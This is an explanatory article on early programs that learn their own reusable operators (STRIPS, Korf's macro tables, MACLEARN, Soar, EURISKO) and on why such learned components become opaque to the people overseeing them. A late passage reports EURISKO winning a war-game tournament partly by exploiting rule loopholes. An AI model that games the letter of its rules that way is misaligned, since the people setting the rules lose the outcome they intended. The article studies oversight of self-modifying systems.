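# Problem solvers that learn their own reusable operators, and why the operators can become hard to understand

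## What is a learned operator, and why would a program make its own?

Some computer programs solve a problem by trying actions in different orders until one sequence reaches the goal. A few also save parts of the sequences that worked and treat each part as a new action, called a learned operator, that they can use on later problems. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, traced the idea to Saul Amarel's 1968 paper on the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle and named the robot planner STRIPS as the first program to use it. Agents that run on language models now store procedures for reuse in much the same way. These stored pieces can greatly reduce search. But they accumulate, and because no person wrote them, the people responsible for the system may not know what a given piece does or why it is there.

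MACLEARN, a program that Glenn Iba wrote at GTE Laboratories, is a small and complete example. It plays peg solitaire, in which each move jumps one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The aim is to finish with a single peg. The commercial version, Hi-Q, starts with 32 pegs around an empty centre, so every solution takes 31 jumps. *A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) reports that the program failed when it worked on the full board alone, even when it could store sequences of moves as it went. Iba then gave it five boards, roughly from easy to hard, beginning with a four-by-four square. The program kept its stored sequences from each board to the next, and it solved all five. Iba had it discard the 15 sequences that had appeared in no solution and ran the boards again. This time MACLEARN solved the full Hi-Q board in seven steps,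 using six stored sequences and then one ordinary jump.

### States, operators and search

A *state* is a description of the problem at one moment, here the arrangement of pegs and holes. A *goal* is a condition that some states meet. An *operator* is an action that changes one state into another. Iba's program represents each operator as a pair of patterns. The "before" pattern must match part of the board, and the "after" pattern then replaces that part. For the jump, "before" is peg, peg, hole and "after" is hole, hole, peg. The jump can apply anywhere on the board, in any of four directions. It is the program's only *primitive*, meaning an operator that the designer supplied.

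*Search* means applying operators to the starting state, then to the states that result, and so on until one of them meets the goal. This can take too long when there are many states. The ordinary Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19, and Korf calculated that a computer making a million twists a second would need 700,000 years, on average, to solve one by brute force.

Most programs therefore use a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for choosing what to try next. Often this is a quick-to-compute formula that estimates how close a state is to the goal. MACLEARN's formula ranks boards first by how few separate groups their pegs form, then by how few groups their holes form, then by how few pegs they have. The program always continues from the best-scoring state it has found.

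For some puzzles, the obvious heuristics for estimating distance to the goal give a program no guidance. Korf tested four of them on the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to find the true distance from each one to the goal. The average state is 8.76 moves away. For almost every heuristic score, the states that shared it were also about 8.76 moves away on average, and the states with the most promising scores were slightly further from the goal than the rest.

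### What a macro saves

A *macro-operator*, or macro, is a sequence of operators that a program stores and uses as if it were one operator. Suppose a puzzle has 3 operators and a 12-step solution. A program with no heuristic may have to consider 3^12 = 531,441 sequences of that length. If the program has stored a four-step macro, and the solution is that macro repeated three times, then it has 4 operators to choose from at each step instead of 3, but the solution is only 3 steps long, and there are only 4^3 = 64 sequences of that length.

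The gain depends heavily on how often the macro fits into the solution. With *b* primitives, a solution of *d* steps, and one macro of *k* steps that fits *m* times, the number of sequences to consider is (*b* + 1)^(*d* − *m*(*k* − 1)). If the macro in the example fits twice, the count is 4^6 = 4,096. If it fits once, the count is 4^9 = 262,144, about half the original number. If it never fits, the count is 4^12 = 16,777,216, roughly 32 times as many as without the macro, which is a good reason for a program to keep macros selectively.

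Every macro in MACLEARN unfolds into ordinary jumps, so it can only lead to states that the primitives could already reach. A good macro reduces the search needed to reach them, especially where the heuristic is misleading. To find such macros, MACLEARN tracks the heuristic score along a path of moves and, when the score reaches a peak, stores the moves that lead there from the previous peak. The score is lower between the two peaks, so a program guided by it would normally be slow to try those moves. With the macro, the program can get from one peak to the next in a single step.

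Rubik's Cube needs a more extreme form of the same trick. Once some of the small cubes are in place, a player generally has to move them again to position the others, and Korf observed that every published solution does this. Korf's macros may disturb the finished part of the cube as long as they have restored it and added to it by the last twist. This makes it hard to see, partway through a macro, that it is making progress.

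### Operators, choices and ways of learning

Macros are new operators, but a system can also learn rules for choosing among the operators it already has. *Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (Mitchell, 1990) describes a controller for a small mobile robot that looked for garbage cans in a laboratory. The robot started with goals, actions and a planner. When it met a new situation, the planner worked out a sequence of actions that should achieve the current goal. The controller then derived the conditions under which the same reasoning would hold, and stored a rule that led straight from those conditions to the first action of the plan. These rules gave the robot no new actions, but they let it choose among its existing ones faster. In a typical run, the first decision took 34.3 seconds. A similar decision took 5.5 seconds because the program had kept some intermediate results, and once it had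 learned rules for the situation, it needed 0.2 seconds.

Learning has its own rules, for proposing a new component, testing it and deciding whether to keep it. Iba wrote these rules for MACLEARN, and the program could not alter them. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, stored its own heuristics as data that it could rewrite and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for present-day agents, which keep reusable procedures called *skills*. Object-level skills, such as a routine for collecting wood, act on the task, while meta-level skills act on the agent, for example by writing a new tool, changing a prompt or reorganising the agent's memory. A faulty wood-collecting routine spoils the tasks that call it, but a faulty routine for reorganising memory may affect everything the agent does afterwards, including what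 it learns.

Mitchell's robot ran on Theo, a framework that Mitchell and colleagues built for self-improving systems. A self-improving problem solver has to decide which concepts to learn, when to learn them, what data and prior knowledge to learn them from, and how to index the results so that it can find them again. These questions do not come up when a program only generalises from examples that a person has chosen. The problem solver also has to be able to examine and change most of its own structure.

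The two programs above handle these questions in simple ways. MACLEARN learns move sequences from its own search path at peaks in the score. The robot learns rules of choice from the planner's reasoning whenever it has to plan. Neither has a good method of indexing. MACLEARN tries every operator it has at every state it expands, and the robot tests its rules one after another, taking about 14 milliseconds per rule. That delay is harmless with the five to fifteen rules the robot typically learned, but Mitchell expected that hundreds or thousands would need a better method.

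### Libraries and layers

Macros, rules, heuristics, functions and skills are all *learned components* if the system made them itself. A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. A system that writes programs can find a pattern that several programs share and replace it with one new function, which researchers call an *abstraction*. The equivalent for a language-model agent is a skill, which is a procedure in text or code that the agent stores and retrieves for later tasks. Ren and colleagues also count changes to the model's weights as skills. The *library* is the full set of components a system can use, including primitives.

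Libraries develop layers because a program can build new operators from ones it has already learned. MACLEARN gives a macro the same "before" and "after" patterns as a primitive, plus an expansion that lists the operators inside it, some of which may also be macros. On the four-by-four board, it built a hierarchy of macros during a single attempt. Much of the power comes from this layering, since a program that has a good short sequence can find a longer one with little extra search.

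It also means that components depend on each other. Iba's pruning step credits only the macros that appear directly in a solution, so a macro that is useful only as part of other macros gets no credit. The program then removes it from the list of available operators, but keeps its definition as long as other macros use it.

### When nobody can say what a component does

*Opacity* in a learned component is the lack of an account of it that is both accurate and simple enough for a person to use. A complete list of a program's instructions is accurate but may help no one, and a simple, reassuring label may be wrong. These two conditions come from the essay *Search versus design*, which contrasts artifacts that engineers build from parts they can explain with artifacts that an automatic process finds by trial and error.

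Philosophers have mostly treated opacity as a relation between a thing and a person. Under Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, as given in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. Schliesser (2026) emphasizes in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* that whoever is responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, add that opacity also depends on the person's purpose and background. In their example, a biologist who wants to know how certain mutations cause a disease will probably find a decision tree (a short list of yes-or-no tests) as opaque as a neural network, because neither shows the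 mechanism. So nobody can tell whether a component is opaque from its format alone.

Some components are opaque because a person cannot usefully read them. *Search versus design* gives the example of a neural network trained to sort lists of numbers. Even if the network passes every test, a person cannot be sure from its millions of parameters that it will correctly sort a list longer than any in the tests.

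Others are easy to read but leave out information the reader needs. One of the rules that Mitchell's robot learned has about eight conditions. Roughly, it applies if the robot has not identified the object in front of it, the forward sonar reading is not between 3 and 15 inches and not between 25 and 100, the battery is above 70 percent, the object is 15 to 25 inches away, and the robot is not already facing it. The robot should then turn to face the object. The rule omits both the goal it serves and the plan it came from. It excludes the two sonar ranges because more urgent goals take over there, one to back away from close objects and one to approach distant ones. If an engineer later decided that the robot should back away at 20 inches instead of 15, they could not tell from the rule that its "15" came from the old setting. Mitchell also noted that as the rules accumulate, the robot considers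 its goals less often, so more of its behaviour comes from rules like this one.

This matters for safety because people may have to predict, correct or remove a component that they did not write. The risk is low with MACLEARN, because its method of joining moves preserves their effects exactly. A bad macro only wastes time, and its two patterns already describe what it does briefly and accurately. The robot's rules are a little harder to correct, because a person has to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. A language-model agent's skills may act on real files and accounts, or on the agent's own instructions, so a wrong prediction about them could do serious harm.

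*Search versus design* grants that testing a simple artifact may be enough, even without understanding how it works. For complicated artifacts, the essay gives the example of aviation, where the US regulator approves a new aircraft based on both flight tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. A program that makes its own operators has no manufacturer to supply that description, so unless the program records one when it makes each operator, someone has to work it out afterwards.

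## How did the first systems turn solved problems into new operators?

Newell and Simon (1959), in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, discussed learning in the General Problem Solver (GPS), one of the earliest general-purpose problem solvers, which they had built with J. C. Shaw. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator that reduces it. It therefore needs to know which differences to look for. Ernst and Goldstein later wrote a program that learned differences for GPS, and Korf (1983), in *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators*, counted it among the first programs to learn efficient strategies. But a difference only helps a program choose among the operators it already has. STRIPS, the planner for a mobile robot at Stanford Research Institute, worked much as GPS did but also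 made new operators from its own solutions.

### From a robot's plan to a macro

STRIPS describes the world as a list of logical statements, such as "the robot is in room R1". Each operator has a precondition (what must be true before the robot can act), a delete list (statements that stop being true) and an add list (statements that become true). The program works backwards from the goal. If it cannot prove the goal from the current statements, it looks for an operator whose add list would help the proof and makes that operator's precondition its next subgoal.

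In the main example in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), a robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS finds that pushing the box through a door into R1 would achieve this. The robot has to be in the same room as the box to push it, so STRIPS adds an earlier step. The finished plan is to go through D1 into R2, then push the box through D1 into R1.

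In this form the plan is hardly worth keeping, because it only works for one box, one door and two particular rooms. Fikes and colleagues decided against generalizing it by simply replacing each name with a variable, for two reasons. First, some names may have to stay. If the robot could only push boxes from R2 to R1, for example, a plan that sent the robot to any other room would fail. Second, simple replacement would still require the robot to start in the room where the box ends up, which happened to be true in the example but isn't necessary for the plan to work.

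To find out which names matter, STRIPS needs a record of why each step works. It keeps this record in a *triangle table*, which for the box plan looks like this:

| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1: go through D1 into R2** | Robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
| **Step 2: push box through D1 into R1** | Box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2; doors work in both directions | Robot in R2 | |
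| **After the plan** | | | Robot in R1; box in R1 |

The row for a step shows every fact the step needs and where each one comes from. A column shows the facts one step adds, for as long as they remain true. "Robot in R2" appears in the row for the push but not in later rows, because the push takes the robot back to R1.

STRIPS then generalises the table. It replaces each occurrence of a name in the first column with a separate variable and rewrites both operators with fresh variables. The result is too general, so STRIPS repeats its original proofs that each step's precondition holds. If a proof works only when two variables are the same, STRIPS makes them the same throughout the table. In the box plan, the proofs require the room that the robot enters to be the room that contains the box, but they do not require the robot's starting room to be the box's destination. The macro therefore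 also covers the case in which the robot enters a neighbouring room and pushes a box into a third room, which STRIPS had never solved.

This method can also generalise too far. Suppose a plan pushes one box to one place and a second box to another. Once the boxes are variables, STRIPS can fill in the same box for both, and the table then implies that this box ends up in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by adding a condition: the first box is still at the first place only if the two boxes are different.

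### Using all or part of a stored plan

The triangle table lets STRIPS use part of a stored plan. To see if it can start at a later step, STRIPS checks the rows from that step down and the columns to the left of it. If all the facts there that the remaining steps need are already true, it can skip the earlier steps. In the box example, a robot already in the room with the box only needs to push. STRIPS can also stop early, and it can drop steps from the middle if no remaining step depends on them. Fikes and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-step plan that STRIPS cuts to three steps.

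A second program, PLANEX, uses the same table while the robot carries out a plan. After each action it checks which part of the plan still needs doing. In one run, the robot entered a room and found a box blocking the door to the next one. PLANEX filled in the variables differently and sent the robot round through a fourth room.

To test reuse in planning, the researchers gave STRIPS five problems in a world of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. Times are in minutes and seconds and include building the new macro.

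| Problem | Time without macros | Time with macros | Search nodes without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then go next door | 3:05 | 3:05 | 10 / 10 |
| 2. Enter a room, push two boxes together, go to a third room | 9:42 | 3:54 | 33 / 9 |
| 3. Cross a room and go through a closed door | 7:03 | 6:34 | 22 / 14 |
| 4. Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 | 51 / 9 |
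| 5. Reach a fourth room through a closed door, then push together two pairs of boxes | no solution | 9:13 | – / 14 |

Stored plans helped little with the third problem because the robot had to open a door, which none of them included, and STRIPS considered several other operators before finding the right one. For the fifth problem, STRIPS joined the macros from problems 3 and 4 into an 11-step plan, much longer than any it could produce from primitive operators alone. The macro from problem 4 had come from pushing three boxes together. After generalisation it meant "push one box to a second, then a third box to a fourth", so it could also be used to form two separate pairs.

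The researchers designed the series of problems behind these results to show how macros could be useful, with each problem building on earlier ones. Korf later said that nobody knew how to choose such a training series, or how much search would remain for problems outside it.

STRIPS deletes a macro when a newer one contains all of it. Only two of the five macros remained after this series, and a second series of eight problems ended with a single 19-step macro. Fikes and colleagues warned that a program that learns plans must also forget some or risk being swamped by them, but they tested only this deletion rule.

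### Korf's table of macros

Macros reduce the amount of search STRIPS does but don't eliminate it. Korf wanted to solve puzzles on which this kind of search fails altogether. GPS and STRIPS achieve subgoals one after another, which works if there is an order in which the program never has to undo a subgoal it has already achieved. Rubik's Cube has no such order in practice, because finished pieces have to move again. Korf called subgoals of this kind *non-serializable*. Korf's Macro Problem Solver still achieves them one at a time, using macros that may temporarily undo earlier subgoals but restore them by the end.

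The Eight Puzzle, a smaller example, has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, with one blank space that a neighbouring tile can slide into. Korf's *macro table* has a column for the blank, then one for each tile, in the order the program will place them. The rows are the positions where a tile might be. The entry for tile 3 in position 6 is URDDLULDRRUL, where each letter stands for a slide up, down, left or right. These 12 slides move tile 3 to its goal position and leave the blank and tiles 1 and 2 where they were.

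The program solves the puzzle without searching. It finds the blank, looks up the macro for its position and applies it. It then does the same for tile 1, and continues along the columns. In Korf's worked example, tiles 3 and 4 are already in their goal positions when their turns come, and the program finishes with five macros and 32 slides.

The table is small because its size depends on a sum, while the number of states depends on a product. The blank can be in 9 positions, which leaves 8 for tile 1, 7 for tile 2, and so on down to 3 for tile 6. The last two tiles then have only one possible arrangement if the puzzle is solvable. This gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 states. Each column needs one fewer macro than it has positions, because a tile already in its goal position needs none, so the table holds 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 macros. For the full Rubik's Cube, 238 macros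 cover about 4 × 10^19 states.

The learning program fills every column of the table in a single search. It starts from the solved puzzle and tries sequences of moves, shortest first. After each sequence, it checks the tiles in order until it finds one that is not home. If the blank and tiles 1 and 2 are home but tile 3 is not, the sequence belongs in the column for tile 3. To find the row, the program runs the sequence backwards from the solved puzzle and records where tile 3 ends up, since the forward sequence would bring it home from there.

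For Rubik's Cube, the macros are too long to find this way. Korf instead looked for two sequences that send the first few pieces to the same places. If the program performs one sequence and then reverses the other, those pieces return to where they started, while other pieces may have moved. The search therefore only has to go half as deep. This search left seven of the table's 238 entries empty, and the program filled them by joining macros it had already found. Learning the whole table took less than 15 minutes of processor time on a VAX-11/780 minicomputer. The program's solutions average about 86 moves, compared with 125 in an informal survey of ten people who could solve the cube.

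Korf justified the time spent on learning by noting that a program fills the table once and then uses it on every later problem. Filling it also takes little time, within an order of magnitude of the time needed to solve a single problem by ordinary search with the same subgoals.

The method only works on puzzles whose pieces can be ordered so that a move's effect on each piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. Rubik's Cube satisfies this in any order, and the Eight Puzzle does if the blank comes first. The Eight Puzzle no longer qualifies if the program's description lists which tile is in each position instead of the position of each tile. Peg solitaire does not meet this requirement, which is one reason Iba chose it to test MACLEARN.

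### MACLEARN's macros and filters

Korf could prove that a macro table exists for any suitable puzzle. MACLEARN has no such guarantee, but it applies to more kinds of puzzle and aims for a few general macros instead of many special ones. It joins the moves between two score peaks into a macro, which must then pass what Iba called a static filter, a check made before the program has used the macro. A dynamic filter later prunes macros that go unused.

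The static filter rejects duplicates, including rotated and mirrored copies. It also rejects macros that unfold into too many primitives (more than seven jumps in peg solitaire). A third test, specific to that game, rejects any macro that leaves its pegs in more than one connected group. Iba ran the series of five boards with five versions of the filter, and MACLEARN solved the full Hi-Q board only with the two versions that included the connected-group test. In the other three runs, unhelpful macros sent the search in the wrong direction at the start. So MACLEARN's success on the hardest board depended partly on knowledge about peg solitaire that Iba had supplied.

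To test whether using new macros immediately helped, Iba made the program finish each problem before using what it had learned. The runs took longer and the library grew larger, apparently because the bigger searches gave the program more chances to propose macros.

Iba also tried MACLEARN on four tile-sliding puzzles: a small warm-up, the Eight Puzzle, the Fifteen Puzzle and the five-by-five Twenty-four Puzzle. Without macros, it solved only the first two. With macros, the results depended on when the program proposed them. Under a loose rule, it proposed a macro whenever the next move might lower the score. Under a strict rule, it waited until the search had to take such a move. MACLEARN solved all four puzzles with the strict rule and macros carried over from each puzzle to the next, but it never solved the Twenty-four Puzzle with the loose rule.

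By the time MACLEARN's successful run had finished the Fifteen Puzzle, it had all the macros it needed for the Twenty-four Puzzle, which it solved in less time and without backtracking. Its library then held the primitive slide and ten macros, the longest of which unfolds into 28 slides. These 11 operators also solved 20 more Twenty-four Puzzles with random starting positions. Korf's tables cannot transfer this way, because a table for the Eight Puzzle is no use on the Fifteen Puzzle. But transfer did not always help MACLEARN, and macros from an easier solitaire board made one of the later boards slower to solve.

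### How Soar makes a rule from an impasse

A macro in MACLEARN records what a sequence of moves does, and the search determines when the sequence is useful. Soar, a general problem-solving system from the 1980s, can learn when to make a move. Its long-term memory consists of if-then rules, and it adds new rules by a process called *chunking*. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes this process in detail.

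At each decision, Soar fires every rule that matches the current situation to work out what to do next. If the rules do not determine the next step, Soar has reached an *impasse*, and it creates a subgoal to find the knowledge that would resolve it. Work on that subgoal may reach another impasse, which leads to a further subgoal below it.

Suppose Soar is working on the Eight Puzzle and its goal is to get the blank into the centre. It can slide tile 8 left, tile 7 up or tile 2 down, but it has no rule for choosing among these moves. This is the first impasse, and Soar creates a subgoal to compare the moves. It starts with tile 8, but it has no rule for evaluating that move, so it reaches a second impasse and creates a second subgoal. There it tries the move on a new description of the board, finds the blank in the centre, and marks the move as a success. That mark is the *result* of the second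 subgoal. It resolves the second impasse, and because it gives Soar a reason to choose tile 8, it then resolves the first impasse too.

Soar makes a new rule, or *chunk*, from each subgoal that produces a result. While working on the subgoal, it records every fact that its rules matched and that existed when the subgoal began. These facts become the "if" part of the chunk, and the result becomes the "then" part. Soar also replaces the labels of particular objects with variables. It uses the same variable everywhere an object appeared, and it requires the variables for different objects to stand for different objects.

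In the example, the chunk is roughly a rule that marks the move under evaluation as a success if it would take the blank to its target position and every other tile is either in place or irrelevant at this stage. The next time this situation comes up, the chunk fires immediately and Soar does not reach the second impasse. No rule tested the number on the sliding tile, so the chunk does not test it either and works for any tile.

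Soar can also reproduce Korf's macros this way. It stores a macro as a set of chunks, each of which selects the right move at one point in the sequence. In *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (1987), Steier, Laird and colleagues calculated that the 35 Eight Puzzle macros would need 230 rules if no two macros shared any. Soar needed 61, because a chunk learned in one part of the board often fits a rotated or mirrored position elsewhere. With well-chosen problems, it learned all 61 in three runs.

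Chunks transferred less in a more realistic task. R1-Soar reproduced about a quarter of an expert system for configuring VAX computers. When it repeated a task, its chunks shortened the solution by a factor of 20 to 200, but they made little difference to other configuration tasks.

### When a chunk is too specific or too general

The quality of a chunk depends on the facts used to build it. If Soar explores a dead end while working on a subgoal, the facts it looks at there may become conditions of the chunk, even if they are irrelevant to the result. The programmer's representation of the problem can also add irrelevant conditions. Korf's program stored the Eight Puzzle as a list of positions ordered by tile number. A program that uses this list cannot look up a position without specifying a tile, so its chunks would depend on tile numbers that do not matter. Laird and colleagues avoided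 this by representing tiles and positions as separate objects.

A chunk that is too specific does little harm. It fails to fire in some situations where it would have been right, so Soar has to learn another chunk for them.

Chunks can also be too general and fire when they should not. One possible cause is that Soar removes conditions that seem to exclude almost nothing, to make matching faster. In the example above, it removes some conditions about the cells next to the blank's destination. Together, those conditions had required the destination to have four neighbours, which only the centre has. Laird and colleagues knew that removing them made the chunk more general, but reported that this had never caused a problem in practice.

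Steier and colleagues describe a more serious cause. Soar sometimes reaches a result because it has nothing left to do. Suppose it is looking for the largest number in a set. It compares each number with the largest so far and finishes when none are left. The answer depends on there being no more numbers, but no rule matched that absence, so it is not on the list. A chunk made from the set 3, 7 and 9 might then pick 9 from a later set that also contains 12.

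To add the missing condition, Soar would have to work out why no further rule had fired. Steier and colleagues judged this computationally intractable, and noted that chunks with the condition could be slower than solving the problem again. Soar therefore leaves the condition out. In 1987 the researchers were looking for ways to recover from the errors that chunks without it caused.

### How much a person could read

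The triangle table comes closest of the four kinds of component to an explanation, because it shows what every step needs and which earlier step provides it. Fikes and colleagues chose the format so that their programs could distinguish a step's purpose from its side effects. An engineer could use it in the same way. But one table stands for many operators, because STRIPS can extract parts of the plan. A 19-step plan has 524,287 possible subsequences. Most of these would make no sense as plans, but STRIPS can use most of the ones that do, and there are too many for a person to read through. The preconditions also get longer as plans grow, and Fikes and colleagues feared that even the program's own theorem prover would be unable to handle those of a large macro.

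A person can read the exact purpose of each entry in Korf's table from its row and column. The entry's macro moves a particular piece from a particular position to its goal position and leaves the earlier pieces in place. Anyone can check this by making the moves. Someone who reads URDDLULDRRUL will not see why those 12 slides work, but they can use the macro correctly without knowing.

MACLEARN's patterns similarly show a reader what a macro does but not when to use it. The 28-slide macro appears as a small picture of the tiles before and after, under a name like "Macro10". Iba compared macros to mathematical theorems, which state that a conclusion follows from certain premises but not when it is worth drawing. The best available clue to when a macro is useful is a count of how often it has appeared in a solution.

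A person can read a Soar rule and see when it applies, but it is harder to see what a group of rules does together. No single item in memory corresponds to a macro. To find out how Soar moves tile 5 into place, a reader would have to pick out the relevant chunks from the 61 and work out the order in which they fire, and some of those chunks also belong to other macros. An over-general chunk is even harder to spot, because the error is a missing condition. The evidence would be in the subgoal that produced the chunk, and Soar clears most of that from its working memory as soon as the subgoal ends.

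## What happened when a program could rewrite its own heuristics?

STRIPS, MACLEARN and Soar all added to their own libraries, but none of them could change the method it used to do so. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spent six years on a program that could. It grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), his 1976 doctoral project, which explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory. It stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by editing and combining these tests. For example, the test for "set of sets" checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. By replacing "set" with "list", AM got a test for a broader concept. In this way it reached the natural numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum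 of two primes. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). By then AM was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat suspected that AM had stalled because its heuristics were about sets and gave poor guidance on numbers. Adding some heuristics for numbers raised the success rate slightly. Lenat therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

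### From large lumps of code to small slots

Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that letting AM's heuristics work on each other repeatedly gave terrible results. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and each part was a single block of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. Changing one word in a page of code usually produces an error, whereas changing one word in a two-line test for a mathematical concept often produces a test for another concept.

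Lenat gradually split these blocks into small labelled pieces called *slots*. For example, many heuristics printed a message at the end, so he moved those instructions into a slot called ThenFinallyPrint. Eventually no general IF or THEN slots remained, and the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The same editing operations that had failed on the large blocks now produced a high percentage of useful heuristics.

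The labels helped because they indicated what kind of code to expect. Everything in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, creates new concepts, has a standard form and takes about ten seconds per concept, so the program could identify which changes would make sense there. Similarly, when EURISKO edited Lisp functions, including some of its own, it succeeded only with those that Lenat had already divided into slots.

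Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, makes a similar argument for recording the reason behind a rule. Suppose three rules recommend lime for spills of three different acids, and the lime runs out. Lye also neutralises acid, so it can replace lime in two of the rules. It cannot do so in the third, for sulphuric acid, because there the lime also serves to form a compound that does not dissolve. The rule alone does not show this second purpose, as with the 15-inch limit in Mitchell's robot.

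Lenat's evidence for small slots comes from six years of experience with one program, without a controlled comparison. The heuristics and the slots changed together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the slots alone.

### How EURISKO worked

EURISKO stored its knowledge in *units*, records made up of slots. One unit described the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its slots listed the categories the gun belonged to, how it did damage, and who had created the unit and when. A slot called Worth rated the gun's value from 0 to 1000. Energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns useless. A separate score, MyWorth, measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program had spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found nothing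 of interest.

EURISKO chose its work at three levels. It first picked a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an *agenda*, a list of tasks with ratings and reasons, and EURISKO picked the task with the highest rating. It then looked for heuristics that might help and ran them. Afterwards it recorded how long the task had taken and what it had produced. If a task failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda, along with other tasks that might help it succeed.

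Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic could work on another heuristic, or on itself, as it would on a number or a weapon. A run log that Lenat (1981) saved on 29 March shows this happening to a heuristic called H1. H1 applies to anything that occasionally gives valuable results but mostly gives poor ones, and it adds a task to find narrower versions of that thing. H1 met its own condition, so EURISKO made five new versions of it, each with a change to a different slot.

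Some of the logged edits were also harmless but not useful. In one of the five versions, EURISKO changed only a 13 to a 5 in the instruction that prints a message to the user. Later in the run, it scrambled the words in another heuristic's short English description. It then marked that version for destruction because the slots that define a heuristic matched those of an existing unit.

### What EURISKO learned from a bad heuristic

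Lenat's fullest example of one heuristic changing another involves a heuristic called H12. H12 had worked many times, and another heuristic was to make more general versions of anything that often succeeds, so EURISKO added a task to generalise H12.

Each heuristic in EURISKO had two tests that determined when it would run. A quick test, If-Potentially-Relevant, ruled out most situations, and a slower one, If-Truly-Relevant, made the final decision. H12's quick test required several conditions to hold at once. EURISKO changed the AND that joined them to OR, so that any one condition was enough. The new version, H12′, passed the quick test much more often. But the change gained nothing, because H12′ passed the slower test no more often than H12 did and its quick test took about as long to run.

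EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic
- never generalise the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic
- never change the main connective (such as AND or OR) in any slot.

One failure is weak evidence for any of these heuristics, and most of them were probably too broad, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept the first heuristic and a variant of the second.

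Another log, which Lenat (1981) saved on 20 March, contains part of the code for this kind of learning. The code belongs to a rule labeled "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", which looks for units whose creations have not led to anything useful. When such a unit's Worth has fallen to 175 or less, the program runs a set of "hindsight rules" on it before deleting it. The order matters because the failed unit is the evidence the program can learn from.

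### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in its national tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values, so no one could try every design. Lenat, who had never played the game, added 146 units to EURISKO by hand to describe the rules.

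EURISKO started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships and changed it at random. It simulated battles between fleets, listed the differences between winner and loser, and wrote candidate rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If several passed, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The process took 1,300 hours of computing time and, according to Johnson, about 10,000 battles.

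The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO had found the value of such a ship when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle that its fleet had otherwise lost. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent sank 50 of EURISKO's ships but lost 19 of its 20. EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament, and most of its opponents surrendered early.

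The organisers then changed the rules, partly by banning repairs during battle, which made the tiny ship much less useful. Many of EURISKO's specific heuristics no longer applied, but it still had a more general one, that the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it. EURISKO used this to design a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if EURISKO won a third time, so it did not compete again.

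Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. EURISKO came up with all the unusual designs and design rules. But each morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed heuristics that seemed wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". The tournament results are therefore poor evidence that EURISKO could manage its own heuristics. The rules that survived were also partly the ones Lenat found easy to understand.

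Lenat admitted that EURISKO had learned little about naval warfare. Many of its discoveries were loopholes in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

The circuit work had more practical value. EURISKO generated designs for three-dimensional microchips, worked out how their outputs depended on their inputs, and checked whether that behaviour was useful. It first worked at the level of charge flowing through semiconductors and quickly reinvented known parts, including a standard type of transistor. James Gibbons, the project's chip expert, decided this level was too detailed, so Lenat switched the program to designing paths for current.

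Heuristics that favoured symmetry then led almost at once to a compact device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. It became the basic building block of the team's designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. Some finds were impractical, such as a memory cell that Johnson says would have worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

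Results in mathematics were more modest. After about 500 hours, EURISKO had considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. A person later agreed with that judgment. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

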